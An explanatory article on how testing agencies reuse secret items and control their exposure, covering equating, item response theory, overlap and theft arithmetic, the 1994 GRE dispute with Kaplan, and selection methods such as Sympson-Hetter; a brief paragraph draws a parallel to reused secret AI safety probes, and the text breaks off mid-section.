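# Item exposure control and item-bank security in high-stakes testing, and the reuse of secret AI safety probes

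## Why testing agencies reuse secret questions

Item exposure control is the practice of limiting how many people see each secret question in educational and professional testing. It matters most for high-stakes tests, whose scores help decide who enters a university, a graduate school or a licensed profession. The agencies that run these tests keep their questions secret but often reuse them on another date or in another country, and each use gives someone a chance to memorize or photograph them.

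In testing, an item is a question together with its scoring key. An agency's item bank is all the secret items it holds. The pool is the part of the bank that the agency draws tests from during a given period, and a form is a fixed set of items given together as one version of a test. An agency might hold 10,000 items in its bank, release 1,000 to the pool for one spring, and print three forms of 100 items each from it.

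### From draft to live use

College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) describes the stages an SAT item goes through. The SAT is an American college-admission test owned by College Board, a non-profit. Staff experts receive an assignment that specifies the skill, subject area and intended difficulty, then write a template. Software uses the template to produce a family of near-identical items by varying incidental details, such as the number of calories a brown bear eats in a day. Other experts check the content, editors check the wording, and outside teachers look for anything unfair to some group of students.

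New items are then tried out on students. Each student who takes the digital SAT answers 90 scored items and 8 unscored trial items, and cannot tell which are which. At least 1,000 students answer each trial item, and at least 5,000 answer an item from each family. Statisticians flag an item for review if more than 90% or fewer than 20% of students get it right, if success on it is only weakly related to success on the whole test, or if stronger students tend to choose one of the wrong answers. They also reject items that favour one group of students over another group of the same ability. Assembly software then builds live tests from the items that pass. Staff keep checking whether an item becomes easier or harder over time for people of the same ability.

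Only a sample of the items in each family goes through the trial. If the sampled items prove about equally hard and have no other flaws, the whole family becomes available for live use, including items that no student has seen. At least a thousand students see each sampled item before it counts towards anyone's score. The College Board treats this exposure as a risk in its own right, and gives trial items only to students in the United States.

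### Making scores comparable

Testing agencies reuse items partly to keep scores from different dates comparable. A university compares applicants who sat the test in March with applicants who sat it in October, and no two forms are exactly equal in difficulty. In the teaching module *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*, Kolen (1988) asks whether student Y is really the higher achiever of two students if Y took the easier form.

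Equating is the statistical adjustment that removes such differences in difficulty. A common way to do it is to put a set of shared items, called an anchor, into both forms. Suppose that forms X and Y have 100 items each and that 20 of these are the same. The March group averages 62 right answers on form X, and the October group averages 66 on form Y. From the totals alone nobody can tell whether the October group was abler or had an easier test. But if both groups average 13 out of 20 on the shared items, they look equally able, form Y must be about four points easier, and a 66 on Y should count as a 62 on X. If the October group averages 13.4 on the shared items instead, it did 2 percentage points better on identical questions. A rough proportional reading would then put two of the four points down to ability and two to the easier form. (Real equating methods also adjust for the spread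 of the scores, and some for the whole shape of the distribution.)

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, repeats the long-standing recommendation that an anchor should have at least 20 items or 20% of the items on the test, and should resemble the full test in content and average difficulty. An agency that follows this advice and includes the anchor in the scored test deliberately reuses old items for about a fifth of a 100-item form. The SAT first used an anchor in 1941 and was still using anchors up to its 2016 redesign.

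The anchor is also where a leak does the widest damage. Suppose the two groups are equally able, but enough October students have seen the shared items to raise their average on those items from 13 to 14, and their average total from 66 to 67. The October group now leads by 5 percentage points on the anchor and by 5 points on the whole test. By the same arithmetic, the entire gap would look like a difference in ability, and the forms would look equally hard. The easy form would then not get its four-point correction, and every October score would be too high, including those of students who saw nothing in advance.

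Some programmes equate forms without shared items. The ACT and the redesigned SAT of 2016 alternated different forms among test-takers, so the groups were equally able by design and any gap in their average scores reflected the forms. This design still reuses old material, because tying a new form to an existing score scale requires one group to take a complete form already on that scale. Moses rates the security concerns of this design as greater than those of the anchor design, which uses shared items.

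### What new material costs

Testing agencies also reuse questions because new tests take time and money to develop. Reuters' *Students who took SATs in Hong Kong had seen questions before*, a 2016 investigation of SAT leaks, reported that a single version of the test could take up to 30 months to develop and cost about $1 million, according to people familiar with the process. A College Board spokesman said that using each exam only once might more than double the fee students pay, which was then up to $54.50.

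These two figures are hard to reconcile. At $1 million each, ten extra forms a year would cost about $10 million, and the College Board had net income of $99 million in the year to June 2014. A doubled fee suggests either that single use would take many more than ten extra forms, or that the $1 million figure omits substantial costs. Neal Kingston, a test-security specialist who had spent 12 years at the SAT's security contractor, told Reuters that single use was the best practice for validity, meaning that scores would measure what they are supposed to measure. He accepted that cost was a constraint, and wanted the College Board to cut back on recycling rather than end it. Single use seems possible, but agencies have mostly chosen not to pay for it.

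Estimates for individual items also suggest that test questions are expensive to develop. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the costs of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what American pupils know. Published figures were scarce, but the panel thought that writing, reviewing and piloting an ordinary item typically costs the industry between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000. The National Assessment spent far more, with piloting alone costing $25,000 to $35,000 for a multiple-choice item.

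Software that generates items from templates lowers the cost of drafting only when an agency needs many items. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Automatic Item Generation*, a study of school mathematics items, found that the method became cheaper than writing by hand only once an agency needed at least 173 to 247 items in one narrow content area, such as the areas of figures. The College Board keeps each family of generated items small because a pool with many similar items would become predictable. Every family still has to go through the trial on live students, even if it cost little to draft.

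### Item response theory

Modern agencies need more from an old item than its place in an anchor. They want to know how it behaves for people at every level of ability, so that they can combine it freely with other items. Item response theory supplies this. It is a group of statistical models that place people and items on one scale, and the College Board uses the three-parameter version for its multiple-choice items:

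P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a test taker answers the item correctly, and θ (theta) is that person's ability, on a scale where the average is often set to 0. The difficulty b is the item's position on that scale. The discrimination a measures how steeply P rises around that point, and so how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people. The parameter c is the probability that someone of very low ability answers correctly, mostly by guessing.

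Suppose a four-option item has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25. For a test taker with θ = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance of a correct answer is P = 0.25 + 0.75/1.37, or about 0.80. A test taker with θ = −2 has a chance of about 0.34, not much better than blind guessing. At θ = 0, where ability equals difficulty, the chance is 0.625. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes b as the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of success, which is true only when c is zero.

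Once an agency has estimated a, b and c for a large stock of items on the same scale, it can equate a test before anyone sits it, because it already knows how hard each item is. The digital SAT works this way. Statisticians estimate the values for new items from the trial, where students answer them alongside established items whose values are held fixed. The agency therefore measures new items against old ones, and it would lose the scale if it discarded all the old ones at once.

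### Why adaptive tests favour a few items

The same mathematics made adaptive tests practical. An adaptive test is a computerized test that picks the next item or block of items based on the test taker's earlier answers. After each answer, the computer re-estimates θ and looks for the item that will give the most information about a person at that level.

The usual measure of an item's usefulness is its information, which equals the squared slope of the curve for P divided by P(1 − P). Without guessing (c = 0), this reduces to a²P(1 − P). Information adds up over the items a person answers, and the variance of the final ability estimate is roughly one divided by the total. An item is most informative when the outcome is uncertain, so a good adaptive test feels moderately hard to nearly everyone. Guessing makes items less informative. With c = 0.25, an item whose difficulty matches the test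 taker's ability yields 0.15a² instead of 0.25a².

An item's information rises with the square of its discrimination, a. If guessing is ignored, an ordinary item with a = 1 yields at most 0.25, while a sharper item with a = 2 yields up to 1.0, as much as four ordinary items. Ten of the sharper items, each well matched to the test taker, would bring the standard error of the ability estimate down to about 0.32; the same precision would take forty equally well-matched ordinary items. A sharper item still gives more information than a perfectly matched ordinary one when its difficulty is off by as much as 1.3 units, on a scale where most people fall between −2 and 2. A rule that always selects the most informative item will therefore select the same sharp items repeatedly, for test takers of quite different abilities.

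The start of the test makes this worse. If the computer begins with the same ability estimate for everyone and selects items without randomness, every test taker gets the same first item. The second is one of two, depending on the first answer, and the third is one of at most four. Everyone's first five questions therefore come from at most 31 items, however large the pool is.

*Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) notes that certain types of items come up most often and many others never come up at all. The agency is in effect using only a small part of the large pool it paid for. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) points out that people can memorize and share this small set. The items most at risk are also the ones that measure best, so the agency would least like to lose them.

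### A few dates or almost every day

When everyone sits a paper test on the same morning, what they remember can help later candidates only if the agency reuses the items, and the agency decides when to do that. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (Stocking, 1993) describes the traditional safeguards for paper tests as rules on how often a form may be reused and how often a candidate may retake the test. It argues that new strategies became necessary once agencies tested continually from large item pools that were expensive to produce.

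In 1994, Educational Testing Service (ETS) offered the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for entry to graduate school, both on paper and on computer. The Los Angeles Times article *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that the paper version took place four times a year, with a different set of questions each time. The computer version ran almost every day and reused some questions from one day to the next. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, said "We don't have an infinite supply of questions" after employees of a coaching company had memorized much of the computer version in a few weeks.

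About 420,000 people were due to take the GRE that year, roughly a quarter of them on computer. Over 300 testing days, that is about 350 computer tests a day. If one pool stayed in use for 60 days, a person who tested on day 31 would come after about 10,500 others, each of whom had seen part of the pool and might have talked about it. Someone who tested on the first day would have had nobody to ask. Agencies reuse paper-test questions from one test date to another, but they reuse continuous-test questions every day the pool is live, so the date of a person's appointment affects what they can learn about the questions beforehand.

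An AI safety probe is a secret prompt or task that an evaluator uses to check how safely an AI model behaves. Good probes are scarce and slow to make, so their owner has to reuse them on one model after another. Each use may let the content reach the developers or the training data of a later model, which would then already be prepared for the probe.

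## Measuring exposure and overlap

The exposure rate of an item is the share of test takers who see it. If 1,200 of the 10,000 people tested from a pool see an item, its exposure rate is 0.12. An agency can also measure exposure by comparing whole tests. The overlap rate is the share of items that two test takers have in common, averaged over all pairs of test takers. Two people whose 30-item tests share 6 items have an overlap of 20%.

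An exposure rate is the share of test takers who see an item, so the number of people it represents depends on how many take the test. At the GRE's 1994 volume of about 350 computer tests a day, a pool used for 60 days would serve 21,000 people, and 4,200 of them would see an item with a rate of 0.20. On a small licensing exam with 500 candidates, the same rate would mean 100 people saw the item.

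An item can also have a low overall exposure rate even though people of similar ability see it often. Suppose an adaptive test gives a hard item to half of the strongest fifth of test takers and to nobody else. Its overall exposure rate is only 0.10, but its rate within that ability band is 0.50. The chance that at least one of five people sees the item is 41% if they are chosen at random from all test takers and 97% if they are chosen from the strongest fifth. *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT*, a guide to a program that simulates adaptive tests, notes that high exposure within an ability band often occurs even when an agency tightly controls the overall rate. High-stakes tests therefore commonly also track exposure within each band.

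### How the two rates are related

Suppose every test has L different items, drawn from a pool of n, and let rᵢ be the exposure rate of item i. The exposure rates add up to L because every test taker sees exactly L items. The average exposure rate is therefore L/n, however the agency chooses items, so if it shows one item less often, it has to show others more often.

Now pick two test takers at random. The chance that both of them saw item i is rᵢ × rᵢ, so the expected number of items they share is the sum of rᵢ² over the whole pool. Dividing by the length of the test gives the overlap rate:

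overlap = (Σ rᵢ²) / L

The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. If V is the variance of the exposure rates, then Σ rᵢ² equals n × ((L/n)² + V), and the formula becomes:

overlap = L/n + nV/L

The first term depends only on the size of the pool and the length of the test. The second is the overlap added by using some items more than others. If all items are used equally, V is zero, so L/n is the lowest overlap that any selection method can reach.

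Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, derived this result so that agencies would not have to compare tests pair by pair, which for 10,000 tests means almost 50 million comparisons. The formula overstates the overlap when there are very few tests, because it in effect also compares each test with itself, but the difference is negligible with thousands of tests. In their example of four five-item tests drawn from a pool of ten items, the formula gives an overlap of 65%, while the true figure is 53%.

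Chang and Zhang (2002), in *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proved that when every item is equally likely to come up, the number of items that a group of test takers shares follows a distribution from the hypergeometric family. An agency can use this whole distribution as a benchmark, not only its average. With 30-item tests from a pool of 500, two test takers share 1.8 items on average. About 15% of pairs share nothing, and fewer than 1% share more than five items.

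Real adaptive tests are some way from this benchmark. Chen and Ankenmann simulated 7,000 adaptive tests of 20 items each, drawn from a pool of 360 ACT mathematics items. They compared four ways of choosing the items:

| Rule for choosing items | Share of pool never used | Highest exposure rate | Overlap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative item | 61% | 1.00 | 30% |
| Most informative item, with a quota for each topic | 63% | 0.57 | 26% |
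| The same, with exposure capped at about 0.20 | 22% | 0.21 | 10% |
| Random choice | 0% | 0.06 | 6% |

The average exposure rate was the same in all four rows, 20/360 or about 0.056, so the differences in overlap came entirely from the variance of the exposure rates. The simulation put 1,000 test takers at each of seven ability levels, from very weak to very strong. Most real test takers are near the middle and would tend to get the same items, so the overlap on a real test with the first rule would probably be higher than 30%.

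Enlarging the pool does little to reduce overlap if the selection rule stays the same. Chen and colleagues also reworked S. Chang's 1998 simulation of 30-item tests. Without any exposure control, doubling the pool from 360 to 720 items cut the overlap only from 37% to 34%. The minimum overlap, L/n, halved from 8.3% to 4.2%, but the formula's second term rose from about 29 percentage points to 30 because the computer kept selecting a small set of items more often than the rest.

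In the same simulation, some pairs of test takers shared far more items than the average. With a cap that aimed to keep every item's exposure rate at 0.10 or below, the average overlap was about 10% in both pools, but one pair shared 60% of their items in the smaller pool and one pair shared 83% in the larger pool. Without a cap, at least one pair got identical tests. A candidate whose friend has similar ability may therefore gain much more than one would expect from the average overlap.

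Chen and colleagues cite a 1998 recommendation by Walter Way that overlap on college-admission tests should not exceed 15%. By the formula, that requires a pool at least 6.7 times the test length, and a larger one if some items are used more than others. Agencies usually estimate the overlap rate from a sample of tests, so the estimate has a margin of error. In *The Asymptotic Distribution of Average Test Overlap Rate in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Choe and Chang (2019) showed how to calculate that margin, which lets an agency check whether one design really has less overlap than another.

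### What a group of harvesters collects

The overlap rate describes what one test taker can learn from one other, but a coaching company or a website can combine the memories of many. *Investigating the relationship between item exposure and test overlap* (2010) calls this item pooling and measures it by the number of items a test taker shares with a whole group.

If k harvesters sit the test independently, each of them misses item i with probability 1 − rᵢ. They all miss it with probability (1 − rᵢ)^k. The chance that at least one of them sees it, and can pass it on, is therefore:

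1 − (1 − rᵢ)^k

Adding this up over the pool gives the number of items the group can expect to collect. Multiplying each item's chance of being known by its exposure rate rᵢ, adding up the results, and dividing by L gives the share of the next test that is already known. Weighting by exposure rate matters because harvesters mostly collect the items that the next test taker is most likely to get.

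If a 30-item test draws evenly on a pool of 500 items, each item has an exposure rate of 0.06. The chance that 20 harvesters who take the test all miss a given item is 0.94 to the power of 20, or about 0.29. With perfect memories, they therefore collect about 71% of the pool, or 355 items, and about 71% of the items on the next test taker's test are already known.

Now suppose that 100 favourite items each have an exposure rate of 0.20 and the other 400 each have a rate of 0.025, so the rates still add up to 30. The harvesters collect nearly all of the 100 favourites but only about 40% of the rest, for a total of 258 items. They have almost 100 fewer items than before, yet they know 79% of the next test. The overlap rate has risen from 6% to 14%.

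The gap between the two pools depends heavily on the number of harvesters:

| Harvesters | Even use: items collected | Even use: next test known | Uneven use: items collected | Uneven use: next test known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6% | 30 | 14% |
| 5 | 133 | 27% | 115 | 49% |
| 10 | 231 | 46% | 179 | 67% |
| 20 | 355 | 71% | 258 | 79% |
| 50 | 477 | 95% | 387 | 91% |

With one harvester, the share known is the overlap rate. Uneven use does the most damage when the group is small. At about 30 harvesters the two pools are equally bad, and beyond that the uneven pool is slightly safer because some of its rarely used items are still unknown, though by then little is left to protect. Using items evenly is therefore a good defence against a few friends who compare notes, but against a large organized group it only delays the loss of the pool.

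No harvester remembers all 30 questions perfectly. If each of the 20 harvesters recalled a random third of the items, the known share of the next test would fall to about 33% under even use and 55% under uneven use. Weak memory widens the gap between the pools because several people see each heavily used item and only one of them has to remember it.

### Simulated theft

Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe an organization that sends thieves to take a test early in a testing window, has them memorize the items they get, and profits by passing those items on to later test takers. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated this kind of attack on three methods of choosing items. They found that the damage could be very severe, especially when the thieves took the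 test soon after a pool went into use.

An early theft does more damage because more of the test takers have yet to take the test. If a pool is used for 60 days, 95% of them are still to come when the theft ends on day 3, compared with 5% when it ends on day 57.

The method most vulnerable to theft picked the most informative item, subject to a cap on each item's exposure rate. The cap is meant to improve security, but always picking the best items pushes many of them up to the cap and leaves others nearly unused, as in the uneven pool above. Even with the cap, 20 harvesters will find almost every item that has an exposure rate of 0.20.

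Yi and colleagues assumed in their simulation that later test takers always answered a stolen item correctly. This is close to a worst case, because a real buyer has to obtain the list, learn perhaps 258 questions and recognize them under time pressure. Liu and colleagues let knowledge spread gradually. In their model, the chance that a test taker knows a stolen item is 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time since the theft and λ is the speed of the leak. If λ is 0.1 per day, half of the test takers know the item after a week and 95% know it after a month. The assumption by Yi and colleagues is therefore too harsh for the first few days after a slow leak, but roughly right later.

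*Conspiracy Theory*, a dissertation from the University of Illinois, examines the assumption that every item is equally likely to be remembered. Its first study found that how well people remembered a whole item was related to the item's difficulty, length and type, and to the person's ability. Its second study used those results in a simulated test and compared them with a simpler version in which thieves were equally likely to steal any item. In both versions, a small group of conspirators could significantly raise the scores of weaker test takers, and the estimated score inflation hardly differed between the two. This is some evidence that a simple formula with the same recall rate for every item is not badly wrong.

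### Duolingo's measures of a bank

An agency with thousands of items needs a summary that staff can monitor from week to week. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes the measures used for the Duolingo English Test, an adaptive test that the language-learning company Duolingo offers continuously. The authors work for Duolingo, so they are describing how their employer checks its own product.

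Their main measure is effective bank size, the number of items of a given type in the bank divided by the number of such items in one test (n/L). (For the test as a whole, Duolingo averages the values for the item types, giving more weight to those that take up more testing time.) They treat a value below 10 as a constrained bank, 10 to 50 as moderately healthy and above 50 as robust, and recommend at least 20 for a high-stakes test.

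Effective bank size is the reciprocal of the lowest possible overlap rate. A value of 20 means that overlap can be no lower than 5%, and Way's limit of 15% corresponds to a value of 6.7, which Duolingo would call constrained. In the example, a 500-item bank and a 30-item test give a value of 16.7, slightly below the recommended minimum.

The authors explain the measure as the number of complete tests an agency could give before any item repeats. This would be true if the agency set each item aside after using it. When the computer draws each test separately from the full pool, repeats begin almost at once. In the example, about 85% of pairs of tests share at least one item even when all items are used equally often. With an effective bank size of 50, about 46% of pairs of 30-item tests still share an item, although they typically share only one or two.

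The bigger problem is that n/L takes no account of uneven use, so the authors add a correction based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Let pᵢ be item i's share of all the items the agency has shown to anyone, which is rᵢ/L. The correction, which they call effective bank use, is:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / n

It equals 1 when all items appear equally often and approaches 0 as appearances become concentrated in a few items. Multiplying it by the effective bank size gives the adjusted effective bank size.

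In the uneven example, each favourite item has p = 0.20/30, or 1/150, and together the favourites account for two thirds of everything shown. Each of the others has p = 0.025/30, or 1/1,200. The exponential of the entropy is 300, so the pool provides as much variety as 300 equally used items. Effective bank use is therefore 300/500, or 0.6, which reduces the adjusted size from 16.7 to 10.

Even the adjusted size makes the uneven pool look better than the overlap rate does. An evenly used bank with a size of 10 would have an overlap of 10%, but the uneven pool has an overlap of 14%. The overlap rate squares the exposure rates, so it gives more weight than entropy does to the most-used items, which harvesters collect first. It is therefore the better guide for judging theft by a small group. Entropy is more useful for showing an agency how much of its bank it is using.

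Duolingo also tracks the highest exposure rate of any item, overall and within an ability band. Von Davier and colleagues describe a ceiling of about 0.20 on the overall rate as a common standard for high-stakes tests. The uneven pool meets that standard, with a hundred items at 0.20 and none above it, yet 20 harvesters would still know 79% of the next test. The ceiling is therefore a weak safeguard when many items reach it.

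Duolingo aims for much lower exposure for some of its own items. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026), also from the company, reports a simulation of 100,000 sessions with two kinds of vocabulary question, in which test takers either judge whether a word is real or fill in a missing word in a passage. The target was a maximum exposure rate of 1%, and the simulated maximum was between 1.1% and 1.2%. Within an ability band, the target was 10%, and the highest rate was about 6% for the missing words and under 4% for the real-or-fake words.

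The adjusted effective bank size was between 294 and 302, out of a possible 595. These figures must be numbers of tests, not items, because a bank of 595 items could not supply nine or more per session while keeping every exposure rate near or below 1%. The selection rule used the bank about half as evenly as it could have, but the bank was so large that this hardly mattered. Twenty harvesters would have about a one in five chance of seeing even the most exposed item, compared with 99% for an item at the 0.20 ceiling. A bank this large is easier to build with short vocabulary questions, which software can produce in large numbers, than with long reading passages or multi-step problems.

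The simulation drew its items' properties from the same statistical model that the selection method relies on, so it shows how the method performs when that model is right. The recommended minimum of 20 is a rule of thumb and is not derived from any model of theft. As of June 2026, the company's dashboard displayed the basic effective bank size, and staff still calculated the adjusted version separately.

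### The GRE in 1994

The GRE shows what can happen when an agency starts continuous testing with too few items. In 1994, Kaplan, then the largest test-preparation firm in the world, memorized much of the computer version. Its dispute with ETS led to a court case, and the federal judge J. Frederick Motz (1997) described the events in detail in his opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*.

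ETS introduced the adaptive GRE in November 1993 and used a single pool until it switched to a second one in early October 1994. At a New York State Senate committee hearing on computerized testing in May 1994, Kaplan and others asked whether early test takers could pass questions on to later ones. ETS assured the committee that the test was secure because the programme had "chosen to use many pools of questions simultaneously". The judge called this assurance ill-founded.

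ETS staff had foreseen the danger. *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of ETS, quotes documents from the lawsuit. A year before the launch, two ETS test developers wrote that they feared a group of examinees might each memorize part of the pool and combine what they remembered. Another test designer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule out an organized group doing this.

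Kaplan's head of GRE products, Jose Ferreira, took the test in August 1994, as did three employees he had sent. Three more took it between late October and mid-November, after the question pool had changed, and reported many of the same questions as one another. Ferreira then recruited 15 others in different parts of the country. He used what the test-takers remembered to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use. Only 18 of the 22 test-takers had seen the second pool, so those 18 contributed an average of about 11 new questions each. Kaplan gave the list to ETS in December.

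According to the opinion, the president of ETS, Nancy Cole, allegedly replied that the questions were old. Two more Kaplan employees then took the test and confirmed that the same questions were still in use. ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December and offered it for only three weeks in January, then for two or three weeks a month until August 1995. It began to rotate pools and sped up work on new ones. It also commissioned studies of the overlap between tests, how easily people could memorize questions, and how much this would raise their scores. *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools* (Zhang and Chang, 2005) later showed that whether several pools are safer than one large pool depends on the conditions.

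Kaplan and ETS publicly disagreed about the risk. A Kaplan spokeswoman told The Daily Pennsylvanian that someone who took the test twice in six months would know 50% of the questions. An ETS spokesman answered that there was "no chance" students could have cheated by memorizing questions, because the pools were so large.

Cole's later testimony was much closer to Kaplan's position. In a deposition that FairTest quotes, she accepted that in November 1994 "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later test taker a substantial advantage. She said she was concerned that so few people had produced so many questions and that their tests overlapped so much.

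But Motz also noted that Kaplan had arguably overstated the problem. Ferreira told reporters that Kaplan had no organized plan and had done nothing a normal student couldn't do, but the company had sent more than a dozen employees to take the test across the country within a few weeks. Motz thought a jury could conclude that Kaplan was exaggerating how easy it was to collect test questions, though he did not decide whether it was, and that it wanted to force the test off the market to gain time to develop its own course for computerized tests.

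Part of this disagreement is about k, the number of harvesters. An ordinary student might know one or two people who had already taken the test, while Kaplan had 18 harvesters. In the uneven pool above, one harvester would reveal 14% of the next test and 18 would reveal about 77%, so Kaplan's harvest is weak evidence of what a student could learn from a friend. Cole's concession is stronger evidence that students were at risk, because it concerns one or two people and because she had strong reasons not to make it.

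ETS sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, breach of contract, fraud and unauthorized access to stored electronic communications. In June 1997 Motz dismissed every claim except copyright, which he left for trial. He wrote that nobody could reasonably have faulted Kaplan if it had simply told ETS about the weakness. The problem was the publicity campaign that followed, which included a letter to the deans of more than 80 colleges and universities.

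The case never reached trial. Viadero (1998) reported in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* that Kaplan agreed in January 1998 to pay ETS $150,000 and not to memorize and reproduce its questions again. The company did not admit to breaking the law, but accepted that some of its actions had been inappropriate and had harmed ETS. It also pointed out that it had never had concrete evidence of widespread cheating on the test.

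## Capping how often a question is shown

An adaptive test that always gives the most informative item overexposes its best items first, so agencies change how the computer chooses items. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) lists 31 methods for doing this, proposed between 1983 and 2005. Most combine or refine a few ideas.

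### Random choice among the best items

The oldest idea is to pick at random from the few most informative items. In the 5-4-3-2-1 method of McBride and Martin (1983), the computer chooses the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the top four, the third from the top three and the fourth from the top two. From the fifth item on, it always chooses the most informative one. If everyone starts with the same ability estimate, each of the top five items is shown first to 20% of test-takers, instead of one item being shown first to everyone.

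The 20% is a minimum, because an item that isn't chosen in the first draw is often still among the best items for the second. After the fifth item, selection is no longer random, so two people of similar ability will tend to get the same items. Kingsbury and Zara (1989) therefore drew from a group of fixed size, such as the best six items, throughout the test.

Random choice is easy to program and needs no preparation, but it does not guarantee a maximum exposure rate for any item. The right group size depends on the pool, and agencies have to find it by trial and error. In studies by Davis that Georgiadou and colleagues summarize, groups of six controlled exposure well and groups of three did not.

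Some later methods replace the group with weights. The computer raises each item's information to a power β and picks items with probabilities proportional to the results. If one item gives twice as much information as another, the computer picks them equally often when β is 0, but picks the more informative one twice as often when β is 1 and 16 times as often when β is 4. A method from 1990 fixed the power at 4. Staff can tune β in the Duolingo method that Sharpnack and colleagues simulated.

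### The Sympson-Hetter method

Sympson and Hetter (1985) put a ceiling on each item. They distinguished between the computer selecting an item as the best one available and the test taker actually seeing it:

P(shown) = P(selected) × K

The control value K is the chance that the computer shows an item it has selected. Suppose the computer selects item A for 50% of simulated test takers, and the agency wants a maximum exposure rate of 0.20. The agency sets K to 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. In the live test, whenever the computer selects A, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shows the item if the number is 0.40 or less. Otherwise it sets A aside for the rest of that person's test and tries the next best item. Items that the computer rarely selects have a K of 1 or close to it.

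Skipping A raises the use of other items. In this example, 30% of test takers would have seen A but now do not. Suppose item B is next in line for all of them, and the computer already selected B for another 15%. It now selects B for 45%, so B needs a K of 0.44, which sends 25% of test takers on to item C. The agency therefore cannot work out all the K values in one step. It has to simulate many tests, adjust every K, and repeat until the exposure rates settle.

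The control values are valid only for that pool and for test takers like the simulated ones. If an agency removes a leaked item, it has to run the simulations again. Stocking extended the method to tests with reading passages, which need separate caps because every question about a passage exposes it again. Davey and Parshall (1995) also made an item's K depend on which items had already appeared in the same test, so that the same clusters of items would not keep appearing together. Their version needs far more control values, because a pool of 360 items has 64,620 pairs.

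The US armed forces use the Sympson-Hetter method in the computerized version of their aptitude test for recruits. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation* gives a target maximum exposure rate of one third for five of the nine subjects and one sixth for the other four. In simulations, nearly all the item pools measured at least as precisely as the older paper test. The original pools for arithmetic and word knowledge did so only after the developers added items. Both subjects had the tighter target of one sixth, but so did two others that needed no extra items, so the cap alone cannot explain the shortfall.

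### Separate caps for each ability band

Half of the strongest fifth of test takers see the hard item described earlier, but its overall exposure rate is only 0.10. The Sympson-Hetter method with an overall cap of 0.20 would therefore not restrict it.

In the 1995 ETS report *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Martha Stocking and Charles Lewis proposed giving each item a separate control value for each ability level. The hard item would get a K of 0.40 in the top ability band. Its exposure rate there would fall to 0.20, and its overall rate to 0.04.

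Stocking and Lewis also replaced the repeated draws with a single draw. The computer ranks the items from best to worst and calculates each item's chance of being the first to pass its exposure check. If the top three items have K values of 0.4, 0.5 and 1, those chances are 0.4, 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) and 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 × 1).

Separate caps keep working if an unusually strong or weak group takes the test, because the control values do not depend on how many people are in each band. But they take more work to set. A pool of 500 items with ten bands needs 5,000 values, and Georgiadou and colleagues cite a study in which removing a single item made the old values unsuitable.

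The computer also has to estimate which band a person belongs in, and its estimates are often wrong early in the test. Stocking and Lewis found in 2000 that control values based on true ability missed their targets for this reason. Basing them on estimated ability only partly solved the problem.

Georgiadou and colleagues report that when Chang and Twu compared five methods in 1998, the Stocking-Lewis bands controlled exposure best and had the lowest overlap, but lost some precision, particularly for very weak and very strong test takers. Pools often have few items suited to these people, so a cap soon forces the computer to use poorly matched ones. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003), which also tested five methods, rated the Stocking-Lewis method the most promising but found that none had every desired property.

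### Saving the sharpest items for later

Chang and Ying (1999) addressed the cause of uneven item use, which is that the computer tends to select items with high discrimination (a). They sorted the pool into layers by a. For a 30-item test drawn from 500 items in five layers of 100, the computer would take the first six items from the layer with the lowest discrimination, the next six from the layer above, and so on. Within a layer, it selects the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. Every test uses six of the 100 items in each layer, so the average exposure rate in each layer is 0.06.

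The most discriminating items come last because they are less useful while the ability estimate is still rough. If guessing is ignored, an item with discrimination a = 2 is four times as informative as one with a = 1 when the difficulty of both matches the test taker's ability. This advantage shrinks to about twofold when both items are one unit too hard, and disappears at about 1.7 units.

Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, say that layering makes exposure rates less skewed. But it does not limit how often any one item is shown, and everyone who starts with the same ability estimate still gets the same first item. Later versions therefore add Sympson-Hetter values within each layer, or temporarily freeze an item that has gone over its limit.

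When the most discriminating items also tend to be hard, the top layer has few items suited to weaker test takers. Chang, Qian and Ying (2001) solved this by first dividing the pool into blocks by difficulty, then filling each layer with items from every block.

Georgiadou and colleagues describe one study of tests with partial credit in which layering reduced exposure and overlap with minimal loss of precision, and another in which it performed poorly on every measure.

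### Eligibility that updates itself

van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, moved the random draw to the start of the test. Before a person begins, the computer decides for each item whether that person may get it, and hides the ineligible items. It then assembles a complete test from the remaining items that meets all the content rules, and shows the best item in it. After each answer, it reassembles the rest of the test around the new ability estimate.

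The chance that an item is eligible comes from a running count. If the computer can always assemble a valid test, the rule is:

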